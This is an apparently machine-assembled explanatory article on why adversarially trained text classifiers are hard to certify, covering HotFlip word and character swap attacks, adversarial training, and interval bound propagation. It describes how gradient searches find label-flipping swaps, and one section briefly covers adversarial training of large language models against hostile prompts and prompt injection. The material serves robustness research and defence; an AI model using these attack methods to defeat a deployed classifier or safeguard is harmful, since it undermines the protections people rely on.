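# Why text classifiers trained on adversarial word swaps often cannot be certified robust

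## What is the difference between surviving an attack and being certified?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a text to one of a fixed set of classes, such as spam or not-spam for an email, or positive or negative for a film review. Its adversarial robustness is its ability to keep giving the right answer when somebody alters the text in small ways that shouldn't matter, such as swapping a word for a synonym or mistyping a letter. Neural networks are often bad at this. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes a classifier that labelled a film review negative when it contained the words "I've finally found a movie worse than" and positive when "found" was changed to "discovered".

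Robustness can be measured with an attack, which searches for an altered text that the classifier gets wrong, or with a verifier, which tries to prove that no such text exists. Adversarial training, one of the most common defences, trains the classifier on the altered texts that an attack finds. The resulting classifiers usually resist that attack well, but a verifier can often prove very little about them. This may reflect a weakness in the classifier or a limitation of the verifier, depending on what each procedure measures.

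### From words to a prediction

A neural text classifier first replaces each word or character with a list of numbers called an embedding vector. The network transforms these vectors layer by layer into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities, giving class i the probability exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ).

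Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. An attacker tries to increase this loss. It is usually cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct class. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give the example of a film review to which a classifier assigns a 0.70 probability of being positive. If the review is positive, the loss is 0.36; if it is negative, the loss is 1.2.

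Verification is easier to describe using the margin, which is the logit of the correct class minus the highest logit among the other classes. A positive margin means a correct prediction.

### What the attacker may change

Any claim about robustness must specify which changes are permitted. Jia and colleagues give each position i in a text x a substitution set S(x, i), the words allowed there, including the original. The perturbation set is every text formed by choosing one word from S(x, i) at each position. Some researchers also impose a budget δ, the maximum number of words or characters that may change in one text.

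Researchers build the sets of allowed substitutions in different ways. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, took synonyms from a paraphrase database and kept those with the same part of speech. For typos, they allowed each letter to be replaced with the character on one neighbouring key of an American keyboard. Jia and colleagues used up to eight nearest neighbours of each word in an embedding space built to keep antonyms apart. At test time, they dropped neighbours that were too implausible in context according to a language model.

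Perturbation sets grow very fast because the choices multiply. Ten words with two alternatives each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 texts. For the film reviews in the IMDB dataset, where Jia and colleagues set no limit on the number of swapped words, the median review has 10³¹ variants and the review with the most has 10²⁷¹.

A budget keeps the number of variants manageable for short texts. Huang and colleagues give the example "you 've seen them a million times ." with δ = 3 typos. The sentence has 26 letters, each with one permitted replacement, so there are 26 variants with one typo, 325 with two and 2,600 with three, or 2,951 in total, not counting the original. A computer can run a small classifier on all of them in moments. But the sentence with the most alterable letters in the same test set has 205, and its perturbation set at δ = 3 contains 1,436,026 texts.

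### Three procedures applied to one sentence

In experiments by Huang and colleagues, a classifier correctly labeled the sentence "about a million times" as negative. They then attacked the classifier on this sentence with HotFlip, which uses the gradient of the loss to estimate which swaps will increase the loss the most. HotFlip did not change the prediction, so the classifier survived the attack.

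An exhaustive check runs the classifier on every variant. Here it found that mistyping "seen" as "sern" flips the prediction to positive, so the prediction was never robust. The attack missed this variant, even though it changes only one letter and is therefore among the 26 simplest.

A verifier checks all the variants together rather than running them one at a time. Interval bound propagation (IBP), the common method that needs the least compute, carries a lower and an upper limit for every unit through the network and produces limits on the logits that hold for the entire perturbation set. Because "sern" breaks the prediction, a correct verifier cannot certify this sentence. It would return "not verified" without identifying "sern" or any other text. It might also return "not verified" for a different sentence whose variants are all harmless, if its limits were too loose to prove it.

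Let m\* be the smallest margin over the whole perturbation set. Ignoring ties, the prediction is robust exactly when m\* is positive.

- An attack computes the margin for the texts it visits. The smallest margin it sees, m_attack, cannot be below m\*, because m\* is the minimum over a larger collection.
- An exhaustive check computes m\* itself.
- A verifier computes a number L that is guaranteed to be no greater than m\*. If L is positive then so is m\*, and, as *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) sets out, that is the certificate.

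The verifier's lower limit L, the true minimum margin m\*, and the smallest margin the attack found, m_attack, satisfy L ≤ m\* ≤ m_attack. Suppose the attack's worst text still has a margin of 0.8 and the verifier's limit is −3. Both results are consistent with a true minimum of 0.5, which would make the prediction robust, and with one of −0.5, which would mean that a failing text exists.

### Four accuracies and two gaps

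Counting over a test set turns these verdicts into percentages:

- Clean accuracy is the share of unchanged test texts that the classifier labels correctly.
- Attack accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly after a particular attack.
- Robust accuracy is the share for which it labels every member of the perturbation set correctly. Huang and colleagues measure it by exhaustive checking and call it oracle accuracy.
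- Certified accuracy is the share for which a verifier proves that every member gets the correct label.

Certified accuracy is at most robust accuracy, and robust accuracy is at most attack accuracy. A text with a valid certificate is robust by definition. A robust text survives the attack because the classifier labels every permitted variant correctly, including the one the attack produces. The second inequality is guaranteed only if the attack stays inside the perturbation set. An attack that uses a different synonym list can push attack accuracy below certified accuracy without contradicting any proof.

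Jia and colleagues rely on this ordering for IMDB, where 10³¹ variants are too many to enumerate. They report attack accuracy as an upper limit on robust accuracy and certified accuracy as a lower limit. The difference between these limits has two parts. The first, the attack gap, is attack accuracy minus robust accuracy, and it measures errors that the attack did not find. The second, the bound gap, is robust accuracy minus certified accuracy, and it measures robust predictions that the verifier could not prove robust.

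An invented test set of ten texts shows how the parts add up.

| Texts | Unchanged text | After the attack | All permitted variants | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | correct | all correct | certified |
| 2–5 | correct | correct | all correct | not verified |
| 6–8 | correct | correct | at least one wrong | not verified |
| 9 | correct | wrong | at least one wrong | not verified |
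| 10 | wrong | wrong | at least one wrong | not verified |

Clean accuracy is 90%, attack accuracy 80%, robust accuracy 50% and certified accuracy 10%. The attack gap, between attack and robust accuracy, is 30 points (texts 6 to 8). The bound gap, between robust and certified accuracy, is 40 points (texts 2 to 5).

With long texts, the column for all permitted variants is usually unavailable. That leaves the 80% that survive the attack and the 10% that are certified, and robust accuracy could be anywhere between them. If it were 80%, the classifier would be as robust as the attack suggested, and the gap would come from the verifier's limitations. If it were 10%, the classifier would have serious errors that the attack missed, and even a better verifier could not validly certify any more texts.

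### Soundness and completeness

A verifier is sound if every prediction it certifies is robust, and complete if it certifies every robust prediction. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) points out that an attack can serve as a kind of verifier, one that declares a prediction robust whenever the search finds no failing variant. This procedure is complete because a robust prediction has no failing variant to find, but it is not sound because the search can miss one that exists, as HotFlip missed "sern".

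Exhaustive checking is both sound and complete, while IBP is sound but incomplete. Soundness alone doesn't make a verifier useful, because a program that returned "not verified" for every input would also be sound. A sound verifier's usefulness depends on how many robust predictions it can certify.

People use incomplete verifiers because complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, as *SoK*, a survey of certification methods, explains (Li, Xie and Li, 2020). In practice, the known complete methods can take exponentially long as networks grow. Incomplete verifiers solve an easier problem but get looser limits. The survey also describes probabilistic verifiers, which accept a small preset chance, such as 0.1%, of certifying a prediction that is not robust.

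Li and colleagues explain that when an incomplete verifier fails to certify a prediction, either the prediction is not robust or the verifier's bounds are too loose to show that it is. Jia and colleagues give the same warning about their own bounds. Proving that a prediction is not robust requires either finding an allowed word swap that changes it or using a complete verifier. A certified accuracy of zero from an incomplete verifier is therefore compatible with any robust accuracy, even 100%, and "cannot be certified" means only that a particular method failed to certify.

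A verifier that is sound in theory can also wrongly certify a deployed network. Its proof usually treats the network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds, and the result can depend on the order in which it adds. Szász and colleagues built networks that exploit these differences to behave differently when deployed than they do in theory, and these networks misled every verifier they tested. Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. *SoundnessBench* (2024) provides test cases designed to expose verifiers that certify too much. Neither problem explains low certified accuracy, since both make certificates too easy to get.

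### What a certificate covers

Even a flawless certificate covers only the listed substitutions. A guarantee against synonym swaps does not cover inserted words, deleted words or paraphrases, and a guarantee against three typos does not cover a fourth. Bouri, Erradi and Saoud (2026) argue in *S-GBT* that many certified defences make the often unrealistic assumption that the defender knows which synonyms the attacker will use.

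A certificate also assumes that the permitted substitutions leave the correct label unchanged, which is doubtful for word swaps. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, examined 26,600 replacements made by an attack that uses the WordNet dictionary. Only 20.2% were synonyms in the sense used in the sentence, while 75.4% were synonyms of some other sense, as when "urge" replaces "recommend" in "I highly recommend it". Nearest neighbours in the kind of embedding space that Jia and colleagues used were even worse, with an average of 0.22 synonyms in the right sense among 30 candidates. Human raters in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) also tended to disagree that the swaps made by several attacks preserved meaning.

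These figures probably overstate the problem for certification. Jia and colleagues allow at most eight neighbours per word and filter them, and they started from an earlier attack whose altered texts kept their labels, according to human judges. A label can also survive a change of meaning, as when a news story about sport is still about sport after a clumsy substitution. But the danger is real, and it grows when the same word is swapped repeatedly. Jia and colleagues found that linking each word to its neighbours, then to their neighbours and so on, would put 19,122 words of a 50,000-word vocabulary into a single group that includes both "good" and "bad". They therefore define every substitution relative to the original text and forbid repeated swaps at the same position.

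If a permitted substitution changes the correct label, a certificate guarantees a mistake, because it ensures that the prediction stays the same. Training a model to keep its predictions constant can also make it miss changes in meaning. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) used random synonym swaps to train the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The success rate of a synonym attack fell from 36% to 11%. But when they replaced one word with its antonym, which usually changes the correct answer, the rate at which the model failed to change its prediction rose from 56% to 63%.

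## How do gradient-based word swaps work, and what does training on them miss?

HotFlip can miss an error only one typo away, such as "sern" in the earlier example, because it doesn't run the classifier on every variant. It tries only the swaps that look most damaging according to the gradient.

Errors that an attack misses affect training as well as testing. In *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP*, Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues (2022) divide defences for language systems into adversarial training, methods that detect or control changes to the input, and certification. They report that most work uses adversarial training, which can only correct the errors its attack finds.

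### Estimating the effect of one swap

In *HotFlip* (2017), Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues designed the attack for classifiers that read text one character at a time. Such a classifier receives each character as a one-hot vector, with a 1 in the entry for that character and a 0 in the entry for every other character in the alphabet. Replacing character a with character b at position i lowers the entry for a by 1 and raises the entry for b by 1.

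Let v stand for that change, x for the text and J for the loss. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the loss as a straight line near the current text, gives

J(x + v) ≈ J(x) + ∇J(x) · v

Since v is zero except for a −1 and a +1, the last term is just the difference between two entries of the gradient:

estimated gain = ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂xᵢ⁽ᵃ⁾

HotFlip computes this for every position and every replacement symbol and picks the largest.

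The formula can also be written with embeddings. Let e_a and e_b be the embedding vectors of the two symbols, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. By the chain rule, the gradient entry for b equals e_b · gᵢ, so the estimated gain is (e_b − e_a) · gᵢ. The estimate is high if the swap moves the embedding far in a direction where the loss is currently rising.

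Estimating the effect of every possible swap takes one forward pass, which runs the network on the text, and one backward pass, which computes the gradient. A text of 200 characters with an alphabet of 70 symbols has 13,800 possible single-character swaps, and measuring their exact effects would take a separate forward pass for each.

A single swap is sometimes enough to change a classifier's label. Ebrahimi and colleagues' classifier correctly labelled a story about the centenary of Soweto as world news. When they changed "mood" to "mooP", it labelled the story as science and technology, with a probability of 95%.

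### Searching for several swaps

HotFlip uses beam search to find several swaps that work well together. At each step, it computes a fresh gradient for each of the b best altered texts so far, extends them by one swap and keeps the b highest-scoring results. The score of a sequence is the sum of the estimated gains from its swaps, each estimated from the text as it stood just before that swap. Finding r swaps takes on the order of b × r forward passes and as many backward passes. For the 200-character text, with a beam of 10 and 20 swaps, that is about 200 of each, whereas exact evaluation of every option at every step would take about 2.8 million forward passes. HotFlip can also insert and delete characters by treating each change as a series of swaps that shifts the rest of the word along.

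Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the attack on AG's News, a collection of news stories in four categories, using a beam size of 10 and changing at most 10% of the characters. They allowed a change only if the resulting string was not a word in the vocabulary, since turning one real word into another is more likely to alter the meaning. The attack made the classifier give a wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.9 on more than 90% of the stories. The changes barely affected crowd workers, whose median accuracy was 87.49% on the original stories and 85.71% on the altered ones.

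HotFlip can swap whole words in the same way, but without further rules it might replace "good" with "bad". Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore required the two words to have the same part of speech and a cosine similarity above 0.8 between their embeddings. They also ruled out swaps of very common words such as "the" and swaps between forms of the same word. Under these rules, one or two swaps could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly.

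The gradient saves less work when substitution sets are small. A review with 200 words and eight substitutes for each has 1,600 single-swap variants, and a computer can run them all through a small classifier instead of estimating their effects from the gradient. Gradient attacks are also harder to use on modern language models, which split words into pieces. *Achieving Model Robustness through Discrete Adversarial Training* (Ivgi and Berant, 2021) points out that such an attack cannot replace a word with one that has a different number of pieces. Many word-level attacks therefore use only forward passes.

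### How the gradient can hide a bad swap

A first-order estimate is reliable for very small steps, but a swap jumps all the way from one embedding to another, and the loss may bend in between. Suppose that each word has a one-number embedding e, that the original word is at e = 0 and that its two permitted substitutes are at +1 and −1. Let the loss, measured relative to its value for the original word, be

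L(e) = 0.1e + max(0, −2e − 1)

The second term is a rectified linear unit, the most common kind of hidden unit. It outputs zero whenever its input is negative. At the original word, its input is −1, so it contributes nothing to the gradient, which is 0.1 there.

| Substitute | HotFlip's estimate | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| e = +1 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| e = −1 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

HotFlip picks the substitute at +1, which is nearly harmless. The other substitute activates the hidden unit and raises the loss by 0.9. The gradient at the original word wrongly predicts that this swap would lower the loss, because the unit only becomes active below e = −0.5.

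One remedy is to check the estimates. Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) note in *White-to-Black* that the swap with the best estimate isn't guaranteed to be the best. Their variant, HotFlip+, uses the gradient to shortlist more swaps and then runs the classifier on each. In the example above, a shortlist of two would reveal the 0.9. Against a detector of toxic comments, HotFlip+ needed an average of 3.2 swaps to change the prediction, compared with 4.5 for ordinary HotFlip with a beam of 10 and 13.8 with a beam of 1. Much of the difference came from comments that were mostly repeated profanities. For the other 85%, the averages were 1.66 for HotFlip+, 2.16 with a beam of 10 and 2.24 with a beam of 1. Ordinary HotFlip therefore often missed a way to cause an error with fewer swaps, which matters when the number of swaps is limited. HotFlip+ took almost three times as long per attack as HotFlip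 with a beam of 10, and it can still miss a swap whose estimate is too low to make the shortlist.

Even with exact losses, a search over several swaps can still fail because it has to choose which partial changes to build on. Ivgi and Berant illustrate this with a short review that the classifier labels positive. After one swap, the probability of "positive" falls to 0.60 for the best candidate and 0.65 for the runner-up. A greedy search continues from the best candidate and fails, because the only two texts that change the label, with probabilities of 0.40 and 0.45, can be reached only from the runner-up.

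### The objective that adversarial training aims at

Let θ be the network's weights and B(x) the perturbation set of a text x with correct label y. Adversarial training aims to solve

min over θ of Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ max over x̃ in B(x) of J(x̃, y; θ)

The inner maximum is the loss on the worst permitted variant of each text, and training looks for weights that minimize the sum of these losses. For long texts nobody can compute this maximum directly, so training instead uses the loss on a variant found by an attack. Each training step attacks the current model on a batch of texts, computes the loss on the altered texts, often together with the originals, and adjusts the weights to reduce it.

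Let x_att be the variant that the attack returns. Since it belongs to B(x),

J(x_att, y; θ) ≤ max over x̃ in B(x) of J(x̃, y; θ)

The attack therefore gives a lower bound on the inner maximum, and training minimises the sum of these lower bounds. A low lower bound does not limit how high the true worst-case loss can be. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, a prediction is wrong when the loss exceeds ln 2, about 0.69. If the highest-loss text the attack finds has a loss of 0.1, the classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on that text, but another variant could still have a loss of 3. Certified training minimises an upper bound, so a value below 0.69 for a text would prove the prediction robust.

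The one-number example shows how training can go wrong. Suppose training can adjust the slope of 0.1 and the weights inside the hidden unit. The unit is inactive at both the original word and +1, the substitute that HotFlip chose, so the gradient for its weights is zero on both texts. Training can therefore only reduce the slope. When the slope reaches zero, the loss at +1 has fallen from 0.1 to 0, and training looks completely successful against the attack. But the loss at −1 has risen from 0.9 to 1.0.

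If training then overshoots and the slope becomes slightly negative, HotFlip's ranking reverses. It picks the substitute at −1, so training finally includes a text that activates the hidden unit. Attacking the model again at every step can therefore uncover errors that earlier attacks missed, but it isn't guaranteed to. A network with millions of weights may have many such units.

### What training on HotFlip achieved

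Ebrahimi and colleagues trained their news classifier on texts altered by HotFlip. A full beam search at every training step would have been slow, so they computed the gradient once and made all the swaps with the highest estimated increase in loss at the same time, altering 20% of the characters. They compared this with ordinary training, training on changes to the embeddings that resemble random noise but are chosen to raise the loss, and training on character changes found without the gradient. They then attacked all four models with the full beam search, using only swaps.

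| Training | Error on unchanged texts | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.27% | 98.16% |
| Character changes found without the gradient | 8.60% | 95.63% |
| Changes to embeddings | 8.03% | 87.43% |
| HotFlip | 7.65% | 69.32% |

HotFlip training was clearly the best of these methods, and it also improved accuracy on unchanged texts. But the beam-search attack still succeeded 69% of the time, so accuracy under attack was at most 31%. Ebrahimi and colleagues call this error rate unacceptable and attribute it mainly to the difference between the attacks used in training and testing. The beam search recomputes the gradient after every swap, while the training attack uses a single gradient for all swaps, so the model had never trained against the stronger search.

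### Why random augmentation covers so little

Jia and colleagues chose random augmentation as their baseline because it doesn't require an attack, whereas adversarial training would have required a search at every training step. Their genetic attack, which keeps a pool of altered texts and repeatedly mutates and recombines them, took over three hours on 1,000 film reviews. At that rate, one pass through 20,000 training reviews would take more than 60 hours. For the baseline, they drew four variants of each training text uniformly from its perturbation set. In a further experiment, they varied the number from 1 to 64.

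The median IMDB review has 10³¹ variants. Four samples cover 4 × 10⁻³¹ of them, and 64 samples cover 6.4 × 10⁻³⁰. A computer processing a billion variants per second would need about 300 trillion years to cover them all.

Random augmentation may still work despite these numbers, because a network does not need to see every text to classify it correctly, and what it learns from four variants may carry over to the rest. The chance that the samples include an error is a more useful measure. If a share p of the variants fools the classifier, K independent samples include at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. When one variant in a hundred fails, this is about 4% for four samples and 47% for 64. When one in a thousand fails, it is 0.4% and 6%. If only one text among 10³¹ fails, random sampling will practically never find it.

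Random augmentation reduces the average loss over the perturbation set, but robustness depends on the maximum loss. If one variant in a million has a loss of 10 and the rest have zero, the average is 0.00001.

Uniform sampling also produces mostly heavily altered texts. In the earlier example of ten words with two alternatives each, only 20 of the 59,049 variants change exactly one word, so random sampling draws one about once in 3,000 attempts. Training can therefore miss an error like the one caused by changing "found" to "discovered". It can also miss errors that need a particular combination of many swaps, because there are so many combinations. Jia and colleagues found that augmentation did not prevent errors of this second kind. It raised a convolutional network's accuracy under the genetic attack from 7.9% to 35.2%, and accuracy was still not high with 64 samples per review. In 87%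 of the remaining errors, the model had given the correct class a probability above 70% on the original review, so the errors weren't confined to borderline cases.

Coverage seems to explain part of the difference between short and long texts in Ivgi and Berant's experiments. They allowed synonym swaps in up to 10% of the words and filtered out substitutes that changed the part of speech, made the text much less probable according to a language model or shifted its meaning too far. This left an average of 28 variants per sentence for SST-2, a set of short film-review sentences, and an estimated average of 2 × 10⁶⁴ per text for IMDB. The IMDB figure is not comparable with the median above because the substitution rules differ.

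On SST-2, training with 12 random variants per sentence gave 84.2% accuracy under attack, close to the 85.3% from the strongest adversarial training tested. On IMDB, the same two methods gave 60.1% and 78.9%. With neither method, accuracy under attack was 80.5% on SST-2 and 41.2% on IMDB. Training on random variants works almost as well as adversarial training when a dozen variants make up a large part of the perturbation set, but much less well otherwise.

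### Learning to resist one attack

A model can learn to resist the texts that its training attack tends to produce but remain vulnerable to others in the same perturbation set. Ivgi and Berant tested this by attacking each of their models in several ways. TextFooler, an existing attack, ranks words by their importance to the prediction and greedily replaces them with synonyms. Their own attack, BFF, uses best-first search, which keeps a queue of the altered texts it has seen and can return to one it had passed over, as a greedy search cannot. They also used a genetic attack and random sampling. Each attack could run the model up to 2,000 times per text.

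The models were trained in two ways. Offline training attacks a finished model once, adds the altered texts to the training data and trains a new model. Online training attacks the current model at every step, as the min-max objective requires. The table gives attack accuracy on IMDB.

| Training | TextFooler | Random sampling | Genetic attack | BFF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70.2% | 73.1% | 54.1% | 49.9% |
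| TextFooler, offline | 77.5% | 67.7% | 56.7% | 52.5% |
| TextFooler, online | 84.2% | 81.1% | 73.7% | 69.7% |
| BFF, online | 84.9% | 87.0% | 81.9% | 79.0% |

Offline training on TextFooler raised accuracy by 7.3 points against TextFooler but only 2.6 points against BFF, and lowered it by 5.4 points against random sampling. The trained model's measured accuracy was 25 points higher under TextFooler than under BFF. All four attacks used the same permitted substitutions, so the extra errors BFF found were within the set of perturbations that the training was supposed to cover.

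In the last row, the model trained online with BFF had the best result against every attack, including the genetic attack and random sampling, which it had not trained on. Its results also vary less across the four attacks, spanning 8 points compared with 25 for the model trained offline on TextFooler. If different searches find a similar number of errors, it is more plausible that few remain. This is good evidence that training on stronger attacks produces models with fewer errors, and it suggests that the attack gap shrinks as well.

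These results do not show how large the remaining gap is. Three of the four attacks use the model's probability for the correct class to guide their search, so they may miss the same adversarial examples, and random sampling is a weak check on a set of this size. The improvement also required much more training time. On IMDB, online training with BFF took 271 times as long as ordinary training. Offline training with BFF took 60 times as long and scored 54.3%, below the 60.1% from training with 12 random samples, which took 11.5 times as long.

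The apparent benefit of training can also depend on how long the tester searches for a successful attack. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) trained a retriever, a model that scores passages by their relevance to a search query, to resist simple insertions, deletions and swaps of characters and words. The attack edited an irrelevant passage until it ranked first. With a search of up to 128 steps and 64 candidates per step, training reduced the attack's success rate from 72% to 9%. With up to 512 steps and 256 candidates per step, the attack succeeded 78% of the time against the same trained model and nearly 100% of the time against the untrained one. The shorter search had therefore missed most of the trained model's failures. Hundreds of edits can turn a passage into gibberish, so these failures are not comparable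 with a synonym swap in a review.

More varied training helps against some attacks but not others. When Tamber and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores a chatbot's answers, on HotFlip swaps, HotFlip's success rate fell from 95.3% to 68.3%. The success rate of swaps proposed by a language model that fills in missing words fell only from 99.3% to 97.0%. After simple edits, changes to embeddings and inserted sentences were added to the training, HotFlip's success rate fell a little further, to 64.7%, and inserted sentences caused almost no failures. The language model's swaps still succeeded 97.0% of the time.

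### Adversarial training of large language models

Recent work applies the same min-max approach to large language models, usually to stop hostile prompts from producing harmful output. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) explains that searching for such prompts word by word takes too much computation for routine training, so many methods change the embeddings instead. They use projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the embeddings in the direction that raises the loss and pulls them back whenever they leave a permitted region. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) adds WARDEN, which gives more weight to the examples on which the model does worst. Tamber and colleagues describe MixAT, a 2025 method that combines embedding changes with paraphrased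 attacks. It improves robustness but often makes the model somewhat less useful. Embedding changes are not always a good substitute for text. *SecPO* (2026) tested six versions of embedding-based training on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model is asked to process. Attacks succeeded between 2.2% and 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on a fixed set of attack texts, so the remaining experiments used attacks made of actual text. None of these training procedures provides a certificate by itself. Gradient search through embeddings can miss the worst point, just as a search through words can, and WARDEN reweights the examples the search finds without bounding the loss on those it misses. Tamber and colleagues evaluate their models only by attacking them, and report that no method was perfectly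 robust to any of the attacks.

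## How does interval bound propagation certify a text classifier?

Interval bound propagation (IBP) can cover the whole perturbation set in one calculation because it works with intervals instead of single numbers, using the limits on one layer to compute limits on the next. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, applied the method to image classifiers, where an attacker may change each pixel by up to a fixed amount. Huang and colleagues and Jia and colleagues adapted it to text in 2019. Their main difficulty was that the few words that can replace a given word don't form a natural interval the way a pixel's possible values do.

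### Carrying the limits through the network

The calculation begins with limits on the embeddings. Jia and colleagues look at all the words permitted at a position and take the smallest and largest value of each coordinate. If φ(w)ⱼ is the j-th coordinate of the embedding of word w, the limits at position i are

lᵢⱼ = min over w in S(x, i) of φ(w)ⱼ

uᵢⱼ = max over w in S(x, i) of φ(w)ⱼ

A word with no permitted substitutes keeps its exact embedding, so its two limits are equal.

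The next step is usually an affine layer, which multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, sums the results and adds a constant. Convolutions and fully connected layers both have this form. An output is highest when every input with a positive weight is at its upper limit and every input with a negative weight is at its lower limit. It is lowest when the limits are swapped.

Suppose a hidden unit computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, where x₁ lies between 0 and 1 and x₂ lies between −1 and 1. Its upper bound is 2(1) − 3(−1) + 1 = 6, and its lower bound is 2(0) − 3(1) + 1 = −2.

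Gowal and colleagues compute the same limits more cheaply from the centre μ and radius r of each interval. For a layer with weight matrix W and constants b,

new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W|r

where |W| is the matrix with all its minus signs removed. In the example, the input centres are 0.5 and 0 and the radii are 0.5 and 1. The new centre is 2 and the new radius is 4, which again gives −2 to 6. This takes two matrix multiplications, compared with four if the positive and negative weights are handled separately.

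The network then applies an activation function. Common ones, including the rectified linear unit, the sigmoid and tanh, never decrease as their input rises, so applying the function to both limits of the input interval gives the limits of the output. For example, a rectified linear unit turns the interval from −2 to 6 into one from 0 to 6.

These two steps repeat until they produce limits on the logits. IBP then compares the lowest possible logit of the correct class y with the highest possible logit of each rival class k:

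L = min over k ≠ y of (l_y − u_k)

L is the verifier's lower bound on the margin, so IBP certifies the prediction if L is positive. The film-review classifiers that Jia and colleagues tested have a single logit whose sign gives the class, so IBP certifies a prediction only if the logit's whole interval lies on the correct side of zero.

Comparing two separate logit intervals can make L lower than necessary. Let h be the hidden unit above, with limits 0 and 6, and suppose the correct class has logit h + 2 and the only other class has logit h − 1. The logit intervals are 2 to 8 and −1 to 5, so L = 2 − 5 = −3 and the check fails. Yet the margin is always 3, because any change in h moves both logits by the same amount. Gowal and colleagues avoid this problem by subtracting one logit's formula from the other before applying the limits. In this example h cancels, so L = 3 and the check succeeds.

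### Extra rules for LSTMs and attention

The rules for affine layers and activations are enough for simple convolutional networks. But the affine rule assumes fixed weights, and two other common designs also multiply quantities that both depend on the text. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a text word by word and, at each step, multiplies its memory of earlier words by gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the memory to keep. An attention layer scores each word, often with the dot product of two vectors, and uses softmax to turn the scores into weights for averaging information from the words. Jia and colleagues derived new rules for these operations.

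To bound a product of two numbers, interval bound propagation multiplies each limit of the first by each limit of the second and keeps the smallest and largest of the four results. This works because the product changes linearly when only one number varies, so its extremes occur where both numbers are at a limit. If a gate lies between 0.2 and 0.9 and a memory value between −1 and 2, the four products are −0.2, 0.4, −0.9 and 1.8, so the result lies between −0.9 and 1.8. For a dot product, the method adds the lower limits of the individual products and, separately, their upper limits.

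The softmax weight of word c is highest when its own score is at its upper limit and all the other scores are at their lower limits:

upper limit = exp(u_c) / (exp(u_c) + Σ over j ≠ c of exp(lⱼ))

Swapping u and l gives the lower limit. For two words with scores between 0 and 1, each weight lies between 0.27 and 0.73.

Each of these intervals is correct, but together they allow impossible combinations, such as both weights being 0.73 when they must add up to 1. Suppose the layer averages a quantity that equals 2 for both words. The true average is 2 whatever the weights, but IBP multiplies each weight's limits by 2 and adds the results, which gives an interval from 1.08 to 2.92.

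### Two ways to enclose the permitted texts

For each position, Jia and colleagues take the minimum and maximum of each embedding coordinate over the permitted words. These limits form a box that contains every permitted word. They permit every combination of swaps, including those that replace every word. The boxes together contain all of these combinations because the limits at one position do not depend on the words chosen at the others.

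When the number of swaps is limited, the boxes still contain every permitted text, but they also contain texts in which every symbol has changed. Huang and colleagues judged this far too loose when only a few swaps are allowed, so they instead used a simplex, which generalises a triangle to more corners and dimensions.

For a budget of one swap, the corners are the embedding of the original text, x₀, and the embeddings p₁, …, p_M of the M texts that differ from it by one swap. The simplex consists of all weighted averages of these corners. For a larger budget δ, Huang and colleagues move every corner except the original δ times as far from it:

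zₘ = x₀ + δ(pₘ − x₀)

To see why the stretched simplex contains every permitted text, take a text with k swaps at different positions, where k is at most δ. Each pₘ differs from x₀ at only one position, so the text's embedding is x₀ plus the k corresponding differences pₘ − x₀. Summing over those k swaps, this can be rewritten as

x₀ + Σ(pₘ − x₀) = (1 − k/δ)x₀ + (1/δ)Σzₘ

The weights on the right are never negative, and they add up to 1 because the sum has k terms, so the text is a weighted average of the corners. For example, when δ = 3 and a text has two typos, it is one third of the original plus one third of each of the two stretched corners.

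The sentence "you 've seen them a million times ." has 26 possible single typos, so its simplex has 27 corners, one for the original and one for each typo. If up to three typos are allowed, the simplex contains the original and all 2,951 altered texts. Each typo's corner moves one letter's embedding three times as far as the actual typo would, so it usually doesn't correspond to any real text.

To bound the first layer, Huang and colleagues compute its output at each corner and keep the smallest and largest value of each unit. Checking the corners is enough because an affine function reaches its extremes over a simplex at the corners, and the activation preserves the order of values. From the second layer on, they use ordinary intervals.

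The simplex excludes many texts that exceed the budget, but it isn't always tighter than the box, because stretching exaggerates the effect of each swap. For example, suppose a text has ten words, each with one substitute and a one-number embedding. The margin is an affine function of these ten numbers and equals 1 for the original text, and the budget is three swaps.

| How much each swap lowers the margin | True minimum margin | Limit from the simplex | Limit from the box |
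|---|---|---|---|
| All ten swaps by 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.50 |
| One swap by 0.40, the other nine by 0.05 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.15 |

In the first case, the box allows all ten swaps at once, so it can't certify the text. In the second, the simplex counts the effect of the most damaging swap three times, and only the box certifies the text. Both limits are valid, so a verifier could compute both and keep the higher one.

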